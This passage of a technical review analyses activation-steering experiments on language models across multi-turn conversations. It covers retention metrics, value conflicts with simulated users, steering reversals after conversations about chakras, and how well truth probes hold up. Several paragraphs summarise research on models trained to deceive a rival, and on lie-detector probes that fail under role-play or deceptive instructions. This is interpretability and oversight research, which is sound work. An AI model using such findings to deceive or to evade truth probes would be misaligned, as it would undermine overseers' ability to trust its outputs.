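But a slope near −1 can occur without a restoring force. Adding D(t) to both sides gives a predicted next value of 15.507 − 0.049 × D(t), which is 15.0 if the current divergence is 10 and 14.5 if it is 20. The current value therefore barely helps predict the next one, as would also be true if the divergence varied randomly around a fixed average. An eight-turn conversation provides only seven changes between turns, too few to distinguish these explanations with any confidence.

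The simpler finding, that divergence did not keep rising, is more convincing. But divergence measures the difference between two models reading the same text. If both became less formal at the same rate, it could stay level while their behaviour changed.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and used a separate model to represent each reply as a vector. When a model debated a copy of itself, the vectors gradually moved towards a region typical of that model, largely regardless of the topic. The same happened when the researchers gave both copies a neutral role or repeated some of the debates with different random seeds.

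However, their numerical test of whether these regions are separate is uninformative. The test divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and any score above 1 counts as separation. The distance between the groups already includes that spread, so the score can't fall below 1. Two models with identical sets of replies would score 2. The published scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, with several below 2. The repeated debates are better evidence that the models settle into characteristic patterns.

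Different models also influenced each other unequally. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku moved 27%. The unsteered baseline in a multi-turn test therefore depends partly on which model plays the user. Herbster and colleagues used copies of the tested model as the user, so part of any movement in their baselines may reflect how that model behaves when it talks to itself.

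### When the baseline moves

A steered score can stay constant while the steering effect changes. Under fixed addition, Llama scored 75 for honesty on single replies, compared with 24 for the unsteered model under the same malicious prompt. Suppose that the steered score were still 75 at turn 5. The effect would depend on what had happened to the unsteered model:

| Unsteered honesty at turn 5 | Steered honesty | Steering effect | Retention |
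|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 75 | 61 | 120% |
| 24 | 75 | 51 | 100% |
| 44 | 75 | 31 | 61% |

The unsteered model could plausibly become more evasive as the user presses it, or gradually stop following the malicious prompt. Leins and colleagues cite work by Yan and colleagues (2024) in which models forgot a user's instructions over many turns and returned to their default behaviour, which for most chat models is fairly honest.

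In the Qwen replication, Herbster and colleagues report that trait scores were more stable with steering than without it. Because the unsteered scores moved more, the size of the steering effect probably changed too. Their finding that the traits held concerns the steered scores and doesn't establish that retention was 100%.

Activation capping shows how a single-turn test can understate an effect for the same reason. Suppose the threshold is 6 and an unsteered model gradually drifts away from the Assistant during a therapy-like conversation:

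| Turn | Position without capping | Position with capping | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 15 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

In a test of the first reply, capping would have no effect, so retention would be undefined. Capping would become useful only later, even though its threshold stayed the same. Lu and colleagues could measure a benefit on single replies because their prompts immediately pushed the model out of its usual persona.

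The effect can also shrink because the unsteered model recovers. In another of their conversations, the user told Qwen to play a broker of insider-trading information, and the unsteered model at first gave unethical advice. After several practical questions about investing, it returned to the Assistant's normal range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs, which left less harm for capping to prevent.

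## When the user pushes the other way

In the honesty and compassion experiments, the opposition came from a system prompt that never changed, but a user who disagrees with the model can answer each reply with a new argument. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, tested steering against simulated users who do this, with pairs of values where neither is wrong. They conclude that steering that looks successful early in a conversation often fades or reverses within ten turns. Their figures support this better for prompting than for activation steering.

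### Two values and two speakers

The values come from a psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten basic values in a circle with conflicting ones opposite each other. One trade-off is between self-direction and security. For example, the user asks whether to leave a stable job for a freer but less predictable one. The other is between universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, and power. For example, a manager might have to choose between strengthening their own department and funding something that helps the whole organisation. Each trade-off has five scenarios.

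The assistants were Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, and Gemma 4 31B played the user. The first user message was the same in every run of a scenario and took no side. There were seven conditions:

- Neither side had a value to promote (one condition).
- Only the user promoted one of the two values (two conditions).
- The user and the steered assistant promoted the same value (two conditions).
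- They promoted opposite values (two conditions).

Liscio and colleagues steered the assistant in four ways. The first was a system prompt, and the second added a corrective instruction whenever a judge model found that the last reply had drifted from the target value. The third was CAA. The fourth, soft CAA, reduces the steering strength when the activation h already points along the steering vector v:

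α' = α × 1 / (1 + e^(h·v))

The vector acts at 88% strength when h·v = −2, 50% when h·v = 0, and 12% when h·v = 2. With five random seeds, the design has 2,850 conversations of ten turns each.

### Reading values from activations

The researchers scored values with a linear probe, s = Wh + b, whose weights convert an activation h into one score for each of the ten values. They trained and checked it on about 67,000 texts from three value-labelled datasets. After every reply, they ran the conversation through the model again and applied the probe to the last token. This separate pass kept the probe from simply detecting the vector they had added.

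The probe scores a text that expresses a value higher than one that doesn't 82% to 84% of the time. Its accuracy varies between values. The rank correlation with graded labels was about 0.75 for security but only 0.24 to 0.30 for power, so the results for universalism and power rest on a weaker measurement.

The researchers rescaled each score so that the training texts average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and then took the difference between the two values in the trade-off:

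A(t) = score for value a at turn t − score for value b at turn t

Value a is the one the models favour without steering, which was self-direction in one trade-off and universalism in the other. Two numbers summarise a conversation:

Temporal Effect = (A(1) + A(2) + … + A(10)) / 10

Net Drift = A(10) − A(1)

Neither number subtracts an unsteered baseline. If a model favours self-direction anyway, its Temporal Effect is positive even when steering does nothing.

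### Which side prevails on average

When only the user promoted a value, the assistant tended to follow. Steering the assistant toward the same value added little for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, although prompting added something for Llama-3.1-70B.

When the assistant and the user pushed in opposite directions, the Temporal Effect was positive in 39 of 48 cases. It usually favoured self-direction or universalism, regardless of which side was promoting that value. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias determines which side prevails.

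This count records only the sign of the score, so it shows that steering seldom pushed a conversation past zero, but not how far steering moved the model. Suppose a model averages 1.0 without steering and 0.2 when steered towards security. Steering has removed four fifths of the model's lean towards self-direction, but the case still counts as a win for self-direction. Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary threshold, because it marks the average balance in the training texts rather than a neutral answer to a question about changing jobs.

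Averages can also hide when the effect occurred. When the system prompt called for self-direction and the user argued for security, Qwen scored 2.10 at turn 1 and between 0.1 and 0.4 from turn 2 onwards. These scores average between 0.3 and 0.6, which counts as a win for the prompt, but the first reply contributes more than a third of the total.

### How much of the fade belongs to steering

Qwen moved towards security even without steering, so its drop from 2.10 is weaker evidence than it looks that steering succeeded early and then faded. When only the user promoted security, Qwen's Net Drift was −1.18. When the user had no value to promote, it was still −0.87, because Qwen tended to favour self-direction strongly in its first reply and more mildly afterwards.

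The user-only condition is the unsteered baseline here. Subtracting its drift gives the change in the total effect of steering between turn 1 and turn 10. For Qwen, steered towards self-direction against a user promoting security, the results are:

| Method | Net Drift | After subtracting −1.18 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | −1.96 | −0.78 | 40% |
| Adaptive system prompt | −1.67 | −0.49 | 29% |
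| Soft CAA | −1.60 | −0.42 | 26% |
| CAA | −1.35 | −0.17 | 13% |

Most of the apparent fade would have happened anyway. Under CAA, nearly all of it would have.

The same subtraction works for the other models and for steering towards security. For security, the baseline is the condition in which only the user promoted self-direction. In the next table, a positive loss means the steering effect shrank between turn 1 and turn 10, and a negative loss means it grew. Coherence is again an LLM judge's rating out of 100.

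| Model | Steered towards | Loss, system prompt | Loss, CAA | Coherence, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Self-direction | 0.78 | 0.17 | 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-direction | −0.20 | 0.26 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Self-direction | 0.76 | 0.13 | 93 |
| Qwen3-14B | Security | 0.85 | 0.91 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Security | 1.12 | −0.72 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Security | 0.79 | −0.06 | 78 |

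For universalism and power, the system prompt's effect shrank in four of the six opposed comparisons, while CAA's effect grew in all six. Across both trade-offs, the system prompt's effect shrank in nine of twelve comparisons, and CAA's shrank in four.

Some of the CAA figures come from text that had become incoherent. In the six comparisons where coherence stayed above 80, the CAA effect shrank in three and grew in three, so the experiment does not consistently show that the first reply overstates CAA's effect when the user pushes the other way. It does suggest that the first reply overstates the effect of system prompts, which can also lose influence when the user doesn't oppose them.

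These comparisons are rough because each figure averages 25 conversations and uses only the first and last turns, and the published drift table has no error bars. The first turn also differs from the later ones, because the user's opposition begins with the second message.

### Steering that breaks the text in one direction

CAA produced fluent text when steering towards one side of a trade-off and repetitive loops when steering towards the other. The difference was largest for the trade-off between self-direction and security. All three models stayed near their normal coherence when steered towards self-direction, but coherence fell below 30 for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B when they were steered towards security.

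The user's opposition doesn't explain the collapse in coherence. When Liscio and colleagues steered Qwen towards security, its coherence was 25 with a user who agreed and 22 with a user who didn't. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 28 in both cases. The model's bias doesn't explain the collapse either, because both Llama models deteriorated when steered towards universalism, which they already favoured. The smaller model's coherence fell to about 24.

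Coherence depended heavily on the steering strength. For each model, the researchers chose the lowest of three strengths that produced a clear shift when the user and the assistant agreed, but they did not require the text to remain coherent. For Llama-3.1-8B steered towards security with an agreeing user, coherence fell from 90 at α = 3 to 28 at α = 4, the strength they chose, and to 12 at α = 5. Raising the strength from 4 to 5 therefore damaged the text further, yet the Temporal Effect barely changed (−0.33 and −0.35). Soft CAA delayed the collapse in coherence but didn't prevent it.

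Broken text can also make steering look stable, because a model that repeats itself produces nearly constant probe scores. In one published conversation, Llama-3.1-70B was steered towards security with CAA while the user argued for independence. Its first reply, a sensible list of considerations, scored 0.87. By the fifth turn the model was repeating the words "lack of" over and over, and that reply also scored 0.87.

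Liscio and colleagues report that activation steering reverts less than prompting. Part of this difference comes from collapsed text, but steering also reverted less in five of the six comparisons where CAA remained coherent.

A second problem is that the researchers derived the steering vectors from the same collection of texts they used to train the probe. The probe might therefore respond to wording that the vector makes more likely, even where a reader would see no stronger commitment to the value. This would favour CAA over prompting, and scoring the text in a separate pass wouldn't remove the problem. The researchers also trained the probe on isolated texts and did not compare its scores for conversations with human judgements. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a probe can detect a variable in a model's activations even if the variable doesn't influence the model's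 choices. A fall in A(t) is therefore weaker evidence than a change in the advice itself.

### Starting odds and evidence

Steering can lose to the user without becoming any weaker. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes how likely a behaviour is at the start, while the text in the context adds evidence for or against it. Their formula is:

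log odds of the behaviour = aα + b + γN^(1−δ)

Here, b is the model's starting log odds without steering, and aα is what a vector adds at strength α. N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the context, γ sets how much the examples count, and δ makes each additional example count for less. (The paper writes m for the steering strength and α for the exponent called δ here.) The probability of the behaviour is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)), which is 50% when the log odds are 0.

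In an invented example, the behaviour is cautious advice, and each user message counts as one piece of evidence for it. The vector pushes against caution, with α = −2. Let a = 1, b = −1, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, so the evidence after N messages is √N. The log odds are then −1 + √N without steering and −3 + √N with it.

| User messages (N) | Cautious advice without steering | Cautious advice with steering | Reduction, in points |
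|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 5% | 22 |
| 4 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 9 | 88% | 50% | 38 |
| 16 | 95% | 73% | 22 |
| 36 | 99% | 95% | 4 |

After nine messages, the user has cancelled out both the vector and the model's original reluctance, and from then on cautious advice is more likely than not. The vector still subtracts 2 from the log odds throughout, but its effect in percentage points first doubles and then almost disappears, because a fixed change in log odds changes the probability most when it is near 50%. A single-turn test would measure a reduction of 22 percentage points, which understates the effect after four messages and overstates it after 36.

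Setting the log odds to zero gives the point at which the context overtakes steering:

N* = (−(aα + b) / γ)^(1 / (1−δ))

In the example, N* is 1 without steering and 3² = 9 with it. Doubling the strength to α = −4 raises N* to 25. A stronger vector delays the crossover but doesn't prevent it, as long as the evidence keeps accumulating.

### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes/no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. They placed up to 128 earlier questions in the context, all answered in line with a persona such as a narcissist or a psychopath. They then steered with CAA towards or away from the persona and recorded the probability of the answer that matched it. For each model and persona, they fitted the four constants (a, b, γ and δ) to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others.

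For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. Harder tests are possible, since each missing strength was predicted from its neighbours on a smooth curve. But the formula also predicted how many examples it took to overtake steering, with a correlation of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B.

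Two other works give partial support. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar S-shaped response to increasing strength from a simplified model. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured responses to steering in ordinary chat and in tasks where the model uses tools. If context and steering simply add up, a new context should shift the response curve towards higher or lower strengths without changing its shape. For Llama-3.1-8B, the strength needed for half the maximum effect rose from 4.8 to 5.9. A shifted curve fitted better than a rescaled one in all five cases Pinto compared, but the shape also changed in three.

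The formula breaks down at high steering strengths, where the model stopped responding sensibly and its answers approached 50/50, however many examples it had seen. The fit also describes averages over 100 sets of examples, so it may predict a single conversation poorly.

Evidence is harder to count in ordinary text than in a list of matching answers. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rated their happiness, sadness and other emotions after each sentence. Steering shifted the ratings, but they still rose and fell with the plot. The paper notes that the amount of evidence varies enormously from one text to another, which makes the formula difficult to apply directly. A user's remark about losing health insurance might count for more than five general remarks about risk.

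### Whether it explains the value conversations

The formula explains how a constant push can succeed early and fail later, but it only partly fits the results of Liscio and colleagues. If the user's messages were the main evidence, the user's influence should grow with every turn, whichever value they promoted. Instead, neither speaker won consistently, and conversations often moved back towards the model's original preference.

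One case is particularly hard to explain this way. A system prompt and the user both encouraged Llama-3.1-8B to favour power. The model moved towards power for three or four turns, but by turn 7 it had switched to universalism, which nobody had argued for.

The difference may come partly from who writes the context. Bigelow and colleagues supplied a fixed history, so they measured how steering affected the current reply. In a live conversation, the steered model's own replies also become evidence. If those replies supported the target about as strongly as the user opposed it, the two would cancel out, and the starting preference and the vector would determine the outcome. This would give the model's bias a larger role, but neither experiment tested it.

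Steering may also depend on the model's preferences in a way the formula leaves out. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) steered models towards one programming language or library while the prompt asked for another. Steering could often override the prompt in a single reply. It worked more reliably for common choices such as Python and NumPy than for rarer ones such as Seaborn and CuPy.

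Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, go further and argue that a vector can strengthen whichever answer the model already prefers. They built a vector to favour correct answers and applied it to Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety. It favoured the correct answer when the model already preferred that answer, but favoured the wrong answer when the model preferred the wrong one. Under the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, the vector should push in the same direction in both cases.

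The two accounts make different predictions about a user who gradually persuades the model. If the vector's push is constant, it still opposes the user's position after the model has come to favour it. If the push follows the model's current preference, it could start to reinforce the user's position at that point. An experimenter could compare the accounts by measuring the vector's effect on the current reply, using conversation histories from before and after the model's preference changes.

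## When the same intervention reverses its effect

In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a steering vector's effect can shrink almost to nothing but can't change sign. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) report a case where the sign did change in *Linear Representations in Language Models Can Change Dramatically over a Conversation*. Steering that pushed Gemma 3 27B towards answering "yes" to isolated questions pushed it towards "no" on the same questions after a conversation about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions. After a conversation about consciousness, the steering still pushed it towards "yes".

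### A direction for factual answers

Most of the paper is about reading activations, not steering them. The researchers gave the model a yes/no question, added an answer as the model's reply, and recorded the activation h after that answer. They did this with both the right answer and the wrong one. A logistic regression then learned a direction w and an offset b that separated the two:

factuality score = w·h + b

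A positive score means that the classifier treats the answer as factual. The margin compares the two possible answers to one question:

margin = score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer

Take the question "Do chakras show up on an ultrasound scan?", to which the factual answer is "no". With invented scores, the margin could change like this:

| | Score of "no" | Score of "yes" | Margin |
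|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| After the conversation | −1 | 2 | −3 |

A negative margin means that the false answer now looks more factual than the true one. Taking the difference removes any change that affects both answers equally, which is useful here because the consciousness conversation made all answers look somewhat less factual and also reversed the order of the true and false ones.

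### Opposite day

The first test was a short hand-written exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted replies include the claims that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is a million times larger than the sun. After this exchange, Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A factuality direction fitted on questions with no prior conversation also flipped within a few turns, so false answers scored as factual.

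A fairly mundane explanation is that, without a conversation, the factual answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a classifier could have learned to detect either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading this can be, using a game in which a model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete inversion. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to deceive rivals, a classifier fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while one fitted on both kinds scored 1.000. The second classifier also had about twice as many examples, but its score shows that the information about the true bit was still there.

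Lampinen and colleagues took a similar precaution in their main experiments by fitting the direction on questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that it had to separate factual answers from answers that suited the context. This more robust direction also flipped in longer conversations that contained no instruction to give false answers.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

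In these experiments, Gemma did not write its side of the conversation. The researchers replayed scripts from other sources, including ones generated by another language model, and then asked their questions. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers was:

| Questions about | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
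| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | | 0% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 0% means the model consistently answered in line with the false claims. The question sets may be small, since the percentages would fit 18 questions about chakras and 22 about consciousness. Even so, a fall from 14 correct answers out of 18 to none is far too large to be chance.

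The damage was mostly limited to the subject of the conversation. Accuracy on general facts fell by only 4 points in either case, though the chakra conversation also lowered accuracy on questions about the model's identity by 27 points. The internal measure followed the same pattern, with the margin turning negative for questions on the topic and generally staying positive for general facts. A test of only general knowledge after the conversation would have missed almost all of the damage.

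### The steering experiment

The factuality direction comes from activations recorded after an answer, so it can't show what caused that answer. For the steering experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction, which predicts whether the model will answer "yes" or "no" from the activation at the token just before the answer. They again used general factual questions, with and without the opposite-day exchange, to fit it.

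They then steered along this direction and measured how the balance between "yes" and "no" changed on the chakra and consciousness questions. Each set had equal numbers of questions with "yes" and "no" as the right answer, so a model that simply became more accurate would not show a shift towards "yes". The same push had these effects:

| Questions about | With no conversation | After the full conversation |
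|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" |
| Chakras | Towards "yes" | Towards "no" |

The paper shows the sizes of the shifts as arrows on a graph, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for any particular retention value.

This is a current-reply effect, because the steered and unsteered models answered after exactly the same history. The conversation was scripted and steering began only when the model was about to answer, so neither accumulated steered text nor a KV cache left over from earlier steering could have caused it. The repetitive loops that ruined CAA's replies in the twenty-turn test of Xenos and colleagues need many steered turns to develop, whereas this failure appeared in the first steered answer. Recomputing the cache or penalising repetition would therefore not help.

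In a single-turn test, this vector would have appeared to work. Someone who then used it late in the chakra conversation would have got the opposite of the effect they wanted, which is worse than no effect.

Monitoring the factuality direction is not a reliable way to predict these reversals. The margin turned negative in both conversations, but steering reversed in only one. The two directions come from different token positions and may change independently.

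### How a fixed vector can push both ways

Lampinen and colleagues did not establish the mechanism. A simplified calculation shows one way in which it could happen. Suppose that the later layers choose between "yes" and "no" by reading the activation along some direction r. Adding αv then changes the log odds of "yes" by

α × (r·v)

Let v = (2, 0). If r = (1, 0.5) without a conversation, steering adds 2α to the log odds. If the conversation changes r to (−0.5, 1), the same vector subtracts α. Bigelow and colleagues' formula can allow this only if its constant a depends on the context. Increasing the steering strength, the obvious remedy when steering fades, would make a reversed effect larger.

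The chakra result also doesn't fit well with Yu, Li and colleagues' suggestion that a vector strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers. The unsteered model scored 0% on a balanced set of chakra questions, so it must have preferred "yes" on half of them and "no" on the other half. Strengthening both preferences should have produced little overall shift, but the answers shifted towards "no".

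Independent evidence suggests that context changes directions of this kind. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared the vectors that separate true from false statements with and without added context, in four models and on four datasets. In early layers, the two vectors were roughly at right angles, so knowing one gives almost no information about the other. They became more similar in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer. The study measured the models' representations, not the effects of steering, so it supports only part of the calculation above.

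A steering vector also need not resemble anything the model produces naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tested this on two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between an activation with the task and one without it. Replacing the activation with the natural one at the same layer alone achieved less than 2% of the gain from also replacing it at all the remaining layers. This suggests that steering can work by strongly disrupting later computation rather than by creating a state the model would normally reach. The effect of that disruption could well depend on the rest of the context.

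### How far the result generalises

Steering reversed in one of two conversations, in one model giving yes/no answers. The subject matter was unusual, and the researchers chose conversations likely to pull the model away from its normal answers. The experiment proves that reversal can happen, but it doesn't show how often it would, for example with a vector for honesty or cheerfulness in written replies.

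The change in what the factuality direction represents rests on broader evidence:

- It also occurred in conversations that the model wrote itself, so it doesn't depend on replaying someone else's script.
- It was clear in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, though somewhat weaker, and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. The smaller model may simply make less use of its context.
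- It appeared in Qwen3 14B after the opposite-day exchange. The researchers couldn't test the consciousness questions on that model, because it answered only 52.2% of them correctly even without a conversation.
- An alternative method that finds a truth-like direction without labelled answers fared no better. After a conversation, it often classified even general facts worse than chance.

Earlier work suggests the same. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) applied three kinds of probe to four models and found that irrelevant context still had a sizeable influence on how true a statement appeared. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues) studied similar flips in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B when the models were instructed to deceive.

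The representations changed much less when the context contained a story instead of a conversation. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no influence, and one about a language model with Gemma's name gaining consciousness had a little more.

The change was also partly reversible. The researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. In it, the user said that the conversation had been an evaluation and asked the model to identify anything problematic, and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions then moved a long way back towards the correct answers, but did not become reliably positive. The margin for general facts unexpectedly fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers didn't repeat the steering test after this exchange, so it isn't known whether the vector would have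 regained its original effect.

### Role-play or changed beliefs

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as role-play. On this view, the conversation gives the model a role, and its representations adjust to what is true for that role. The facts it learned in training remain available for other roles. The best evidence is a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The factuality representations flipped back and forth with each change of speaker, which would be odd if the argument were steadily changing what the model took to be true. The partial recovery after the corrective exchange also fits this interpretation, because the exchange gave the model the new role of critic.

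Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) complicate this account in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures such as Darwin, and compared false statements the figure would have believed with false statements the figure would have rejected. Under a persona prompt, Llama adopted the figure's identity in every test reply. The classifier scored the statements the figure would have believed as somewhat truer than the others, but still close to the false end of the scale. Role-play changed what the model said far more than what it represented as true.

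Sturgeon and colleagues read activations from statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read them from statements in the model's reply. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's reply. The type of role-play is a more plausible explanation. "You are Charles Darwin" makes the pretence explicit, much as a request for a story does, whereas in the chakra conversation the model speaks as itself and goes along with the user. Perhaps only this second kind of role-play flips the factuality direction, though neither study tested this directly.

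The choice of direction also matters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published classifiers on three models, including Gemma 3 27B, while the models played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The hardest test placed the true answer and the character's false answer after the same persona prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, one classifier's AUROC fell from 0.86 in the easier test to 0.44, and another's fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The researchers then trained a new classifier on simple facts, adding examples in which the system prompt required the wrong answer. Its AUROC never fell below 0.90 on any of the three models.

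So a model can keep a usable distinction between true and false even when a particular direction stops tracking it. But von Klinski and colleagues used only single-turn conversations, and they say gradual drift over long conversations still needs to be tested. Their classifier might also fail after the chakra conversation.

### Extracting vectors from conversations

CAA vectors usually come from short questions with almost no conversation before them. This can be a problem even in short conversations. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors extracted from prompts designed to bring out a style, and found that the traits became significantly weaker when the model summarised text or wrote emails.

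One remedy is to extract the vector in the setting where it will be used. For CAA, a researcher could place the same conversation before both texts in each pair, take the difference as usual, and average over many different conversations. The average keeps what the differences have in common, but components with opposite signs can cancel. If the difference is (2, 0) in one conversation and (−2, 1) in another, the average is (0, 0.5), so the first component, which was the larger one in both, is lost. A pooled vector could therefore be weak everywhere instead of strong in some conversations and reversed in others.

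Varied training contexts don't guarantee success either. The direction that reversed after the chakra conversation came from two contexts, one of which was designed to separate truth from the expected answer.

The direction that best tracks the truth is not necessarily the best one to steer with. In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu also steered a Gemma 2 9B model instructed to deceive rivals, and measured how often it told a rival the truth when the secret bit was 1. Across the strengths tested at layer 32, steering with the classifier direction fitted on both allies and rivals gave rates between only 37% and 52%. The direction fitted on allies alone, which was much worse at detecting the truth with rivals, gave rates between 16% and 93%.

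In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) fit a direction on whole conversations. They had two copies of a model start from opposing opinions and argue for ten rounds, then trained a classifier to find the direction that showed whether a model currently agreed with its partner. They balanced the examples of agreement and disagreement at each turn so the classifier couldn't just learn that agreement tends to come later. In single conversations, the resulting score was too noisy to be very useful, and on average it switched between rising and falling at more than half of the turns. Averaged over many conversations, it followed the rate of agreement much more closely. They used the direction only for measurement, so the study doesn't show whether it would steer a model more reliably than one taken from isolated prompts.

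The most encouraging evidence comes from *DIAL*, whose method remained effective over ten turns once its training included earlier turns. But the method doesn't use a fixed vector, and the test conversations contained nothing that would lead the model to reject the concept.

A direct test would extract one vector from isolated questions and another from the same questions placed after a range of conversations. It would then use each vector to steer a single reply after conversations not used for extraction, including some like the one about chakras. If only the first vector reversed its effect, the cause would be the short prompts used to extract it. If both did, a fixed vector may be unsuitable for that behaviour, and the method would have to adjust the vector's direction as the conversation goes on.

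## When steering appears stronger over several turns

*Linear Representations in Language Models Can Change Dramatically over a Conversation* described a vector that worked on isolated questions but backfired after a conversation. *From Passive to Persuasive* reports the opposite pattern, with steering far more effective over several turns than in one. In emotional conversations, its measure of friendly politeness rose by 0.021 in the single-turn test and by about 0.46 in the multi-turn test, roughly 20 times as much. This doesn't show that single-turn tests greatly understate what steering can do, because the 0.46 figure doesn't compare the steered model with the unsteered one. When the two models are compared, the multi-turn effect is nowhere near 20 times the single-turn effect.

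### Finding where to steer

The researchers used attribution patching to choose the layer and token positions. This method estimates how much each activation contributes to a particular choice of word. They wrote 64 short probes that stop just before a revealing word. In one, a speaker says that floods destroyed entire villages, and the reply begins "That's". A sympathetic reply might continue with "devastating" and an unsympathetic one with "fine".

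The method works in three steps:

1. Run the model on a probe that leads to the fitting word and on one that leads to the unfitting word, and store the activations from both runs.
2. In the second run, calculate how much more probable the fitting word is than the unfitting one, on a logarithmic scale.
3. For every layer and token, estimate how much this gap would change if the activation came from the first run instead.

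Swapping the activations one at a time would need a separate run for each combination, or 640 runs for a 20-token probe in a 32-layer model. Attribution patching avoids this by using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the gap changes as each number in the activation changes:

estimated change = (activation in first run − activation in second run) · gradient

Suppose the activation at one position is (2, 1) in the first run and (1, 3) in the second, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.25). The difference is (1, −2), so the estimated change is 1 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−0.25) = 1. A position with a score of 1 matters more to the choice of word than one with a score of 0.1.

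For emotional support, layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.84 and the next-highest layer scored 1.21, with the highest scores in the last 15 tokens of the prompt. Layer 3 scored highest for emotional disclosure, layer 2 for counter-offers in a negotiation and layer 4 for polite bargaining. These layers are much earlier than the middle ones that most steering work uses. The researchers then added a difference-of-means vector at these layers, at a strength of 2.0 for the emotional conversations and 2.5 for the negotiations.

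They compared this with adding the same vector at every layer and every token, which human raters liked less. That is a weak baseline, because it adds the vector 32 times for each token. The comparison doesn't show whether attribution patching finds a better layer than trying each one, as Panickssery and colleagues did.

### Two replies and four conditions

The multi-turn test continued real conversations between people. The emotional ones came from a collection of text messages, and the negotiations from a collection of bargaining dialogues about second-hand goods. Mistral-7B-Instruct played the other person. After the human part of the conversation, the two models took turns:

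1. Mistral writes a message.
2. Llama replies, with or without steering.
3. Mistral answers.
4. Llama replies again, with or without steering.
5. Mistral writes a final message.

This gives four conditions, which the paper labels UU, US, SU and SS. The first letter stands for Llama's first reply and the second for its second, with U meaning unsteered and S meaning steered. Some of the paper's table captions describe the letters as referring to two different agents, but the sequence in its appendix shows that both refer to Llama.

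"Multi-turn" here means two replies, far fewer than the 10 or 20 in other experiments. The single-turn test also began with the earlier human messages, so it had a conversation history too. The two settings differ mainly in whether the model replies once or twice.

In principle, the four conditions can show whether steering compounds. The next table gives the share of negotiations in which a program detected gratitude from Llama as the buyer. The program looks for phrases such as "Thanks for your time".

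| Condition | First reply | Second reply | Gratitude | Change from UU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UU | Unsteered | Unsteered | 18% | |
| SU | Steered | Unsteered | 39% | 21 |
| US | Unsteered | Steered | 44% | 26 |
| SS | Steered | Steered | 51% | 33 |

If the two effects added up, steering both replies would raise gratitude by 47 points, and if they compounded, it would raise it by more. The observed increase was 33 points. Part of the shortfall could come from the scoring, if a conversation counts only once however often the buyer says thanks. Even then, two independent effects would bring the total to 58%, but the observed total was 51%. The other five style markers in the negotiations, such as hedging and apologising, also changed by less than the sum of the two separate effects.

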